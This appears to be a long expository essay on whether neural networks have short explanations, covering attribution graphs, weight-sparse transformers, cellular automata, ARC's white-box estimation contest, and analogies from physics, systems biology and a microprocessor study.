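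3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The strength of a connection is the activity of the node it starts from multiplied by the weight between the two nodes. The strengths of all connections into a feature add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph by deleting the nodes and connections that least influence the answer.
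5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, group similar ones by hand, and change them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a substitute model with 30 million features. Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also shows a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

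The substitute's performance without error terms is a fair measure of how much it has captured. For an 18-layer research model, a substitute with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on about 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easy cases but also all of the model's mistakes. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly, but only because those terms add back whatever the substitute missed.

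Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The table shows how the size of one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym, changes with the amount of pruning. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

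| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The last step adds 99 nodes but raises the score by only 0.04.

Picking one feature out of 10 million takes about 23 bits, so a list of 55 nodes takes about 160 bytes, not counting their connections. But a reader can't interpret the list without the substitute that defines the features. If the activity at each token consists of even 1,000 numbers, 30 million features need 30 billion weights just to read it, and more to write their outputs. The graph therefore has low conditional complexity, given a dictionary that may be larger than the model.

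Each graph also covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Substitutes with more features tended to have narrower ones. Explaining when the model produces "during" would require combining many graphs with different nodes.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There are several reasons for the failures:

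- The graphs take attention as given. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Wang and colleagues had explained mainly this part of the computation and left out the MLPs.
- Error terms sometimes hide everything of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with erratic spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
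- The substitute may reach the same result by different steps. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but drifted apart over further layers.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to show which features lead the model to attend to a word. According to the interpretability website Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have also replicated and extended the original method.

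### Training a network to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary language models are hard to isolate, partly because each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most connections don't exist. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. These models learn to work with few connections during training, whereas pruning a finished model removes connections it already relies on.

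The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15 nats when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The parts of these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and a connection is a single nonzero weight.

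One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The entire circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. An opening double quote and an opening single quote activate different channels, which are positions in the list of numbers that the layers pass along.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
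3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend and the second neuron's signal as the content to copy. From the final token, it therefore skips the text in between, attends to the opening quote, and copies its type.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a closing double quote, and a negative value a closing single quote.

The circuit performs the task almost perfectly by itself, and the model fails without it. Nine weights of 16 bits each, with 30 bits to locate each one among a billion possible positions, take up about 50 bytes, roughly the length of the English sentence "Find the opening quote and use the same kind again."

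These 50 bytes explain only this task. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give the same average as one among five, so the circuit can mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. The model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The short explanation of the circuit thus predicted errors that the correct rule for closing brackets would not.

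### What the small circuits cost

For models with the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in the dense one, averaged over the tasks. Part of this difference may come from counting single neurons and weights, which suits a network that learned to use few of them. A dense network might have a small circuit if described using features spread over many neurons.

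The sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Computer chips multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, so they gain little speed when most of the numbers are zero. For a given total size, making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

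As with pruned models, the positions of the remaining weights also take up space. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11 bits per remaining weight, in addition to the 16 bits for its value. The models also have a dense table of which token tends to follow which, with about 4.2 million entries for 2,048 possible tokens. The table is there so that the sparse weights don't have to store these frequencies. The models are therefore a small example of a mechanism combined with a long but easily understood table.

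Gao and colleagues worked through circuits by hand for only three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple. Each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. The circuits also fail a stricter test, in which the parts outside the circuit take values from random pieces of code rather than their averages. For complex behaviours in more capable models, the researchers expect extremely large circuits even if all goes well, and they say some behaviours may "fundamentally defy simple description".

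The results show that training can produce a network with short explanations for some behaviours, but not that existing networks have explanations as short. To connect the two kinds of network, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with translators between them at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to produce the other type. The same procedure had a weaker effect in another task. The dense model evidently has a counterpart to the sparse model's signal, but it may compute it in a far more complicated way.

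A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, supports this caution. It reports that a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models have explanations of their own, but that far fewer do in the dense models it examined, including a small Pythia model.

### Several explanations of one network

A small circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly. Individual circuits also had more than one valid interpretation.

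They then started from two procedures and looked for each of them inside the network:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

To check a match, the researchers replaced the network's internal values with those from another input and compared the new output with the procedure's prediction. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. Explanations can therefore match a network's intermediate steps and still contradict each other. However, the task has only two true-or-false inputs, so there are four cases to distinguish, which is unusually few for such tests.

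Larger networks also have redundancy. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes some language models in which many separate groups of components do the same thing, and others in which some components take over when researchers switch others off, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to the task of supplying the right name. They copied the activity of a few heads from one prompt into another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. They define a circuit's size as the smallest number of heads for which this works more often than a chosen threshold. GPT-2 small needs three heads. Five models of the same design, trained from different random seeds, need two each, although some need three at a 95 percent threshold. All six models are about 99 percent accurate.

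The explanation of the same behaviour in GPT-2 small thus involves 26, 13 or three heads, depending on what the circuit has to do. Wang and colleagues froze all the heads outside their circuit, so the circuit had to do everything that heads do for this behaviour. The study by He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and looked only for the heads that carry the answer. Under such a specific criterion, the smallest circuit can be unique. In each of the five models trained from different seeds, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough.

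They also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish such a claim. Let D be the information that one experiment gives, on average, for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network for which the claim would be false. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting the claim below α, the number of experiments must average at least

log(1/α) / D.

Testing the claim that a certain pair of heads transfers the answer more than 90 percent of the time, at a significance level α of 5 percent, takes at least 179 experiments if the true rate is 95 percent and at least about 5,200 if it is 91 percent. If two networks with different mechanisms always give the same outputs, the divergence D is zero for experiments that observe only outputs, so no number of those experiments can show which mechanism a network uses.

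In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. This makes statements such as "three heads are enough" much more secure. But the certified claims are about which heads carry an answer, and such a claim can be true even if nobody knows how those heads compute what they carry.

### Whether the shortest explanation is the right one

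Several explanations can share the minimum length, and an explanation can be the shortest and still be wrong about how the network works. If two groups of neurons do the same job and either is enough, the shortest account of the outputs includes only one of them, but an account of what happens when parts fail must include both.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could either accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Choosing the shortest explanation is another way to break a tie, but which one is shortest depends on the language they are written in. With only "and", "or" and "not", their first procedure takes four operations and the second takes five. If the language also has single operations for "not both" and "one but not the other", each takes three.

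## Cellular automata and predicting a network without running it

ARC wants explanations that predict a network's average behaviour with no more work than sampling takes. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes can't be predicted with less work than running them, even when their rule fits on one line. His main examples are cellular automata.

The simplest kind of cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1. All cells update at once, and each new value depends only on the cell's old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number.

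### Rule 30

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In binary, 00011110 is 30. Put in words, a cell copies its left neighbour, but flips the copy if the cell itself or its right neighbour was 1. From a single 1 in an endless row of zeros, the rule produces these rows:

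| Step | Cells (all others are 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 |
| 2 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The left edge is easy to predict. From step 2 on, every row starts with 110, and the fourth cell alternates between 0 and 1. But the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, looks random, and Wolfram's program Mathematica used it for years to generate random numbers.

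Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. Running Rule 30 for a million steps to find the value of its middle cell takes roughly a trillion cell updates, and nobody knows a much faster way to find it.

Rule 90, by contrast, has a shortcut. It sets a cell to 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours was 1 at the previous step. Starting from a single 1, only every other cell can be 1 at step t. If those cells are numbered from 0 to t, cell k is 1 exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k does. At step 5, or 101 in binary, cells 0, 1, 4 and 5 are 1. At step one million, checking any cell takes about 20 comparisons.

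Computational irreducibility is different from Kolmogorov complexity. A very short program can generate the two million cells in the millionth row of Rule 30, but it may take a long time to run, like the training code for a Go-playing network.

### What has been proved

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about its middle column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether zeros and ones are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the n-th value takes work at least proportional to n. All three appear to be open. The mathematician Erica Jen had shown that two neighbouring columns cannot both repeat forever, but that doesn't settle whether the middle one does.

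In 2004, Matthew Cook published a proof that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Patterns that move along the row carry the data, and their collisions process it. Because Rule 110 is universal, no procedure can decide, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that Rule 110 can run other programs without becoming exponentially slower. This rules out a general shortcut like the one for Rule 90, where the work grows only with the number of digits in the step count, because it would speed up every program by more than known theorems allow. But these results concern the hardest starting rows. Others are easy to predict, such as a row of zeros, which never changes under Rule 110.

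Wolfram also conjectures that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally powerful as any other, which would make irreducibility common.

### Simpler automata inside complicated ones

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether someone willing to ignore detail could still predict such automata. They looked for a coarse-graining, which replaces blocks of cells with single cells that follow a simpler rule of their own:

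1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a translation that turns each possible block into a 0 or a 1.
3. Run the original rule for N steps and translate the result.
4. Check that some other rule, applied once to the translated starting row, always gives the same answer.

With blocks of up to four cells, they found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110. The other 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents with left and right or 0 and 1 exchanged. Larger blocks might work for these too.

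Rule 146 produces random-looking patterns, but grouping its cells into blocks gives a pattern that is easy to predict, and this can be checked by hand. The rule outputs 1 for 111, 100 and 001, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the cells are divided into blocks of three, with 111 translated as 1 and every other block as 0. Three ones in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. A block is therefore all ones after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all ones at the start. This means that three steps of Rule 146 act on the blocks as one step of Rule 128, which outputs 1 only for 111 and is easy to predict any number of steps ahead.

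The prediction is always right, but it gives very little information. If the cells start at random, one block in eight is solid at first, one in 512 after three steps, and one in 32,768 after six. From then on, the coarse-grained automaton is almost all zeros, while the original keeps producing complicated patterns.

Rule 110 has an even less informative coarse-graining. No row can produce the pattern 01010 under this rule, as one can confirm by trying the possible predecessors. If 01010 counts as 1 and every other block of five cells as 0, the coarse-grained row is all zeros after one step and stays that way. This prediction always holds, but it reveals nothing about what Rule 110, a universal computer, is computing. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that irreducible detail doesn't rule out a simple description on a larger scale. But the description is useful only if it keeps what someone wants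 to know, as temperature and pressure do for physicists studying a gas.

### What a shortcut would be for a network

Irreducibility concerns how the amount of computation grows as a process continues, whereas one pass through a network ends after a fixed number of layers. Llama-3-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token, however hard the question is, so a shortcut for a single output would have to use fewer. The modular addition network has such a shortcut, since adding two numbers and taking the remainder replaces a few hundred thousand multiplications. For most purposes, though, running a network once takes so little computation that a shortcut wouldn't save much.

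There is more to save on an average over many inputs, because sampling must run the network again for each one.

Wolfram's claim is most plausible for long interactions, which resemble an automaton most closely. A model that acts as an agent changes its surroundings and then takes the result as input, so the computation grows with every step, and a prediction must cover the surroundings as well as the network.

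In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), Wolfram applies computational irreducibility to machine learning. He writes that the more fully a system uses its computing power, the more irreducible it becomes and the harder it is to train. He takes ChatGPT's success as a sign that writing an essay is computationally easier than people had thought. If he is right, a network that writes essays may be less irreducible than its size suggests.

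In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Stephen Wolfram trained grids of cells in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. He switched the rule at random cells and kept the changes that did not make the result worse. The grids learned tasks such as producing a pattern that dies out after a set number of steps, but he could not find a readable account of how they did it. He compares training to building a wall from irregular stones, using whichever ones happen to fit. The comparison may be apt, but his evidence is mostly that the grids look complicated. Networks trained on multiplication modulo 113 also looked complicated at first.

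An online forum post from late 2022 used irreducibility to argue against interpretability. It argued that advanced AI systems resemble living things, whose interactions with their surroundings are often irreducible. The most efficient way to predict such a system would then be to run it in its exact environment, and tracing its circuits would take an unrealistic amount of time. The post cited the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up, as a warning. It recommended coarse models, such as game theory, which can reliably predict a few things. One commenter went further and argued that interpretability cannot contribute to long-term safety at all.

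The post considers the reply that researchers can read every weight in a network but not every connection in a brain, and answers that this would speed up the work only moderately. That conclusion seems premature, because brain simulators lacked most of the numbers they needed, so their failure is poor evidence that a fully known system has no shortcut. Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible, either. The post's advice is also hard to follow in practice, because nobody can run a model in the exact environment it will encounter later. Its argument is stronger against predicting an agent's every move than against predicting whether the agent will ever do one particular thing.

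### Deducing an average from random weights

ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents an algorithm that estimates the average of each output of an MLP with random weights, over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any input. The algorithm reads the weights of a particular network and makes its estimates for that network.

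A neuron in a wide network adds up many inputs, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. If the total has mean m and standard deviation s, its average after ReLU is

m Φ(m/s) + s φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. For a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.70. The next layer's weights turn these averages into the means of its own totals, and the calculation repeats until the last layer.

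The spread of a total depends on how the neurons feeding into it vary together, so the algorithm also tracks the covariance of every pair. The totals don't follow a bell curve exactly, and more accurate versions correct for this with cumulants. The first two orders of cumulants are the means and covariances, and all higher orders are zero for a true bell curve. The third order measures lopsidedness, both in single neurons and among groups of three.

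For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². ARC's researchers proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the width. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth polynomial functions in place of ReLU, and an error of at most about 1/n². In experiments with ReLU, 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. They did especially well at estimating the probabilities of rare outputs.

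They become less accurate as networks get deeper, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers conjecture that for L layers of width n, the error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. For K = 3, going from four layers to 32 at the same width would raise this limit by a factor of 512.

### The 2026 contest

ARC and AIcrowd turned the problem into a public contest with $150,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd, entrants submit a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average activity of its neurons. The contest counts the program's operations, so faster computers give no advantage. The score is the mean squared error in the last layer, reduced if the program uses less than its full operation budget, and lower scores are better. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing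 the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

In Phase 1, which ended in the summer, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and in Phase 2 they have 16 layers of 1,024. Each phase's budget is enough to run its network about 65,000 times. The table compares some published entries, using scores from the public leaderboard or the participants' own measurements.

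| Network | Method | Score, in billionths |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers of 256 | Plain sampling | 647 |
| 32 layers of 256 | Deduction with approximate fourth-order cumulants | 1,653 |
| 32 layers of 256 | Evenly spread inputs, corrected by deduction | 91 |
| 16 layers of 1,024 | Plain sampling | about 1,200 |
| 16 layers of 1,024 | Deduction with third-order cumulants | 5.4 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The most successful ones chose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles every activation, so a method only has to choose the input's direction and can account for its length with a formula. skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026) used a set of directions that mathematicians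 had designed to cover a sphere evenly, and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

In *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Team Puffi combined such a set with deduction. They ran the network on 66,048 directions: 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, plus their opposites. They also used the weights to deduce the averages in layer 9, where errors have not yet built up much. The difference between the deduced and sampled averages shows roughly how far off the sample is at that layer. They estimated how much of this error would reach layer 32 and subtracted three quarters of it. On 50 test networks, this correction lowered the squared error by 17.6 percent (95 percent interval: 8 to 26 percent), so most of the accuracy still came from running the network.

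jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, describes limits on both approaches. The participant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealized, infinitely wide version of the network, no other fixed set of as many directions with non-negative weights could lower the error by more than about 0.02 percent. Another, trim_qewas, replaced the means and covariances in a deductive method with their true values at every layer. Even this perfect version would have placed only about fifth, so no better way of calculating those quantities could have won.

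The survey also shows a risk in simplifying a network by dropping its minor parts. When ely2sh removed neurons that were active on only a handful of 1,024 test runs, the error hardly changed, but raising the threshold for removal to 16 runs doubled it.

Some of the deductive methods also contain constants that nobody can derive. In a separate account of the contest, jamesrahenry reports that multiplying one formula's answers by about 0.992 makes them three times better, and that two teams found this constant by trial but could not explain it. In the same account's comparison across networks of many shapes, sampling overtook deduction at a depth of about 24 layers when the width was 64, and at more than 48 layers when the width was 1,024. At the shape used in Phase 1, the two were almost exactly tied, so improvements to sampling were enough to decide the result.

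### A wider and shallower network

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to give deduction a better chance. The ratio of depth to width is now 1/64, the same as in ARC's experiments with four layers of width 256.

Deduction has done far better on these networks. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo published a method that ranked about tenth in September. Tracking only means and covariances left a mean squared error of 3.9 millionths. Adding third-order cumulants and a rough treatment of the fourth lowered it to 0.021 millionths, using a quarter of the budget. By 504aldo's measurement, this is about 200 times better than plain sampling. Choosing the sampled inputs more carefully would narrow the gap, but the best published Phase 1 entry that did this was only seven times better than plain sampling.

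The method is partly empirical. It approximates most of the fourth-order cumulants by multiplying each covariance by a constant, and 504aldo fitted one constant per layer using eight public networks. This roughly halved the error, but why it works is an open question. The AI model Claude wrote the code under 504aldo's direction. The leading entries do better, but their methods are unpublished.

These results are provisional because Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October, and AIcrowd will rank the finalists on networks they have not seen. So far, deduction clearly beats sampling on wide, shallow random networks. On the deeper, narrower networks of Phase 1, it worked best as a supplement to sampling.

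The algorithm reduces computation but does not shorten the description of the network. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, the covariances alone fill a table as large as the layer's weight matrix, and the third-order cumulants take up several more tables of that size. A network with random weights is the reverse of Rule 30, because it has no short description without the seed, yet an algorithm can find its average output with far less computation than sampling.

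ARC hopes to develop good estimates for random networks first and then adapt them as training adds structure. Adapting them may be much harder. For the trained 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number, ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough just to match sampling.

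## Gases, cells, microprocessors and food webs

ARC's algorithm for random networks predicts an average output without following any single input. Physicists have treated gases in much the same way since the nineteenth century. Biologists, engineers and ecologists also work with systems whose full description is missing or unusable, and each field gives up something different to get a short explanation.

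### Four numbers for a gas

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Even if each were just a point, recording its position and velocity would take six numbers, or 1.5 × 10²³ for the whole litre. At four bytes each, they would fill 600 billion terabytes, and the list would be out of date almost immediately. For most purposes physicists use the ideal gas law instead:

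PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant.

The law follows from adding up collisions. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces between two opposite walls of a box, a distance L apart, at speed v. It hits a given wall every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of N/V times the average of mv². This average equals kT. The pressure therefore depends on the molecules' velocities only through one average.

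The average is also very stable when there are many molecules. For N molecules, it typically differs from its expected value by a fraction √(2/N), which is 14 percent for a hundred molecules and about one part in 100 billion for a litre of air.

This works because swapping two molecules makes no measurable difference, and because so many move almost independently that their differences cancel. Each molecule also collides billions of times a second, so its motion soon becomes unrelated to its earlier motion.

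Physicists who use the ideal gas law give up the locations of individual molecules and a little accuracy. For carbon dioxide at ordinary pressure, the law is off by about half a percent. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals introduced two more constants for each gas, which remove most of that error.

### Whether neurons are like molecules

Some neuroscientists hope for a similar description of the brain, somewhere between single cells and behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy fails because atoms in a gas are all the same and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory going back to the animal's birth. They accept that a rough model of, for example, how the brain controls eye movements could be useful. But they argue that no compact model of a brain or a trained network could do tasks that depend on a world nobody can describe briefly.

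Neurons in a trained network aren't interchangeable. If two of them swap their incoming weights but keep their outgoing ones, the network usually computes something else. But parts can differ and still average out. Air is a mixture, mostly of nitrogen and oxygen, yet the gas law uses only the total number of molecules, not the number of each kind. In the modular addition network, the errors of neurons with different phases largely cancel. The neurons in ARC's random networks also differ from one another, although predicting their averages takes far more than four numbers.

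Long memory is the harder problem. Training leaves traces of particular facts in the weights, and a question about one athlete's sport depends on one of those traces, so no average can supply the answer. But a short law may still describe the total. Allen-Zhu and Li, for example, measured 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Like the gas law, this figure describes a total without the details. Researchers can use it to estimate how much a network can hold, but not which facts it holds. So long memory is a strong objection to a compact model that answers questions as the network does, but a weak one to compact laws about averages.

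### Models with more parameters than the data can fix

Cells contain thousands of kinds of molecules, so the gas law's conditions fail there. Systems biologists describe parts of a cell with equations for how fast each reaction runs. In 2004, Kevin Brown and colleagues published a model of the MAP kinase cascade, a chain of proteins that passes on signals from growth factors. The model has 48 parameters, and experiments determine few of them separately. It can still predict well because its predictions depend mostly on a few combinations of parameters. Researchers call such models sloppy.

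Radioactive decay gives a simple example. A sample contains equal amounts of two substances with decay rates a and b, and a detector measures only the total that remains:

fraction left = (e^(−at) + e^(−bt)) / 2.

If both rates are 1, then 36.8 percent is left at time 1. Raising both to 1.1 leaves 33.3 percent. Raising one to 1.1 and lowering the other to 0.9 leaves 37.0 percent, a change about 19 times smaller. We can therefore estimate the sum of the rates quite well from the data but their difference only badly, though predicting the total hardly requires the difference.

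Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this with the Fisher information matrix. If a model gives observation x the probability P(x), the entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

gᵢⱼ = −Σₓ P(x) × ∂² log P(x) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ.

The matrix shows how easily observations can reveal a small change in the parameters. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of parameters, and the eigenvalue gives that combination's importance. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones are called sloppy. If one combination's eigenvalue is 10 billion times smaller than another's, inferring it takes about 10 billion times as much data, and it has to change 100,000 times as much to have the same effect.

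One of their examples is a particle on a line that, at each step, stays where it is or hops up to three places left or right. Seven parameters give the probabilities of these moves. After one step, an observer who sees where many particles landed can estimate all seven separately, and no combination matters more than another. After several steps, the combination that matters most is the rate at which particles appear or vanish, followed by their average drift and then by how fast they spread.

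For instance, some particles might make all seven moves equally often, while others never hop two places but make the other five moves equally often. The two kinds are easy to tell apart after one step, but they spread at the same rate. After 100 steps they form nearly the same bell curve, with heights at the centre that differ by less than a tenth of a percent.

The other main example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues used 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and the rest for the influence between nearby spins. They looked at fewer and fewer of the spins in a 64-by-64 grid at its critical temperature, where patches of aligned spins occur at every size. Two combinations of parameters stayed important, one for the outside field and one for how far the temperature is from critical. The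 other combinations mattered less as fewer spins were observed.

Neither model is sloppy when an observer can see every step or every spin, so whether a short explanation is enough depends on what someone wants to predict. Biologists who use one give up the separate reaction rates, which they may need later. For example, a drug that blocks a single reaction could make the cell's response depend on a rate that earlier experiments did not determine.

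Physicists can often derive the smaller model systematically. In biology this is usually difficult, as Machta and colleagues acknowledge, though in 2014 Mark Transtrum and Peng Qiu reduced the 48-parameter model to 12 parameters.

Machta and colleagues also included a neural network from an earlier study in their comparison. Its eigenvalues fall off roughly geometrically, like those of the decay and cell models, so each combination of weights matters much less than the one before. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), a review of this work, predicts that it will be useful in machine learning. *Invariance before structure* (2026) links this kind of compression to the similar internal representations that develop in networks with different starting weights and designs.

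For language models, though, sloppy directions may not be safe to ignore, because a fact that matters in only one sentence in a million barely affects an average. When Merullo and colleagues removed such directions from a model, it lost many of its rarer facts.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Neuroscientists who analyse a brain can't check their conclusions against a known answer. To get around this, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the usual methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its circuit, including 3,510 transistors, all of one physical type. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and could record or change anything in the simulation. It produced about 1.5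 gigabytes of data per second.

Engineers have a good explanation of such a chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two numbers. It stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Each part consists of smaller circuits, down to logic gates made of a few transistors. The methods recovered very little of this:

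| Method | What it got right | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Picked out those that store information between clock ticks | Reported several types of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Identified 1,560 that every game needs | Suggested that 186 belong to a single game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Nothing useful | Found strong responses in transistors with no direct role in brightness |
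| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Showed that the registers, which hold data, affect the accumulator, which holds results | Missed the reverse influence in Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six signals | Recovered the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Did not show how the chip processes instructions |

The most instructive mistake involves the 186 transistors. Disabling one of them stops only one of the three games from drawing its first picture, so a researcher might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. In fact it does some small job, such as helping to add two bits, that happened to matter only in that game. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the experiment if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also note that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one,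 much as the researchers who studied modular addition knew to look for waves.

The list of the chip's connections is short enough that length wasn't the obstacle here. Each transistor has three terminals, and 12 bits are more than enough to say which wire each terminal connects to, so the list takes up about 16 kilobytes. A full account of the chip's instructions might well be longer, but it is easier to use because a reader can understand the adder once and then forget the transistors inside it.

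The experiment shows that standard methods can fail on a system that people understand completely, so their failure on a neural network is poor evidence that no short explanation exists. But it doesn't show that one exists. Engineers planned the chip's modules before building it, and training involves no such plan. Jonas and Kording are also cautious about generalising from the chip to the brain, which evolved.

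The engineers' explanation is unusual because it loses almost no accuracy. It ignores exact voltages, but each logic gate pushes its output back towards a clean 0 or 1, which keeps small errors from building up. A trained network has no comparable mechanism, so errors in a summary of it can grow from layer to layer.

### Forests and invasive species

Ecologists have neither a designer's plan of an ecosystem nor a complete map of its interactions. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, distinguish the limit on how well any model could predict an ecosystem from how well existing models do. Better data and models can close the gap, but can't raise the limit.

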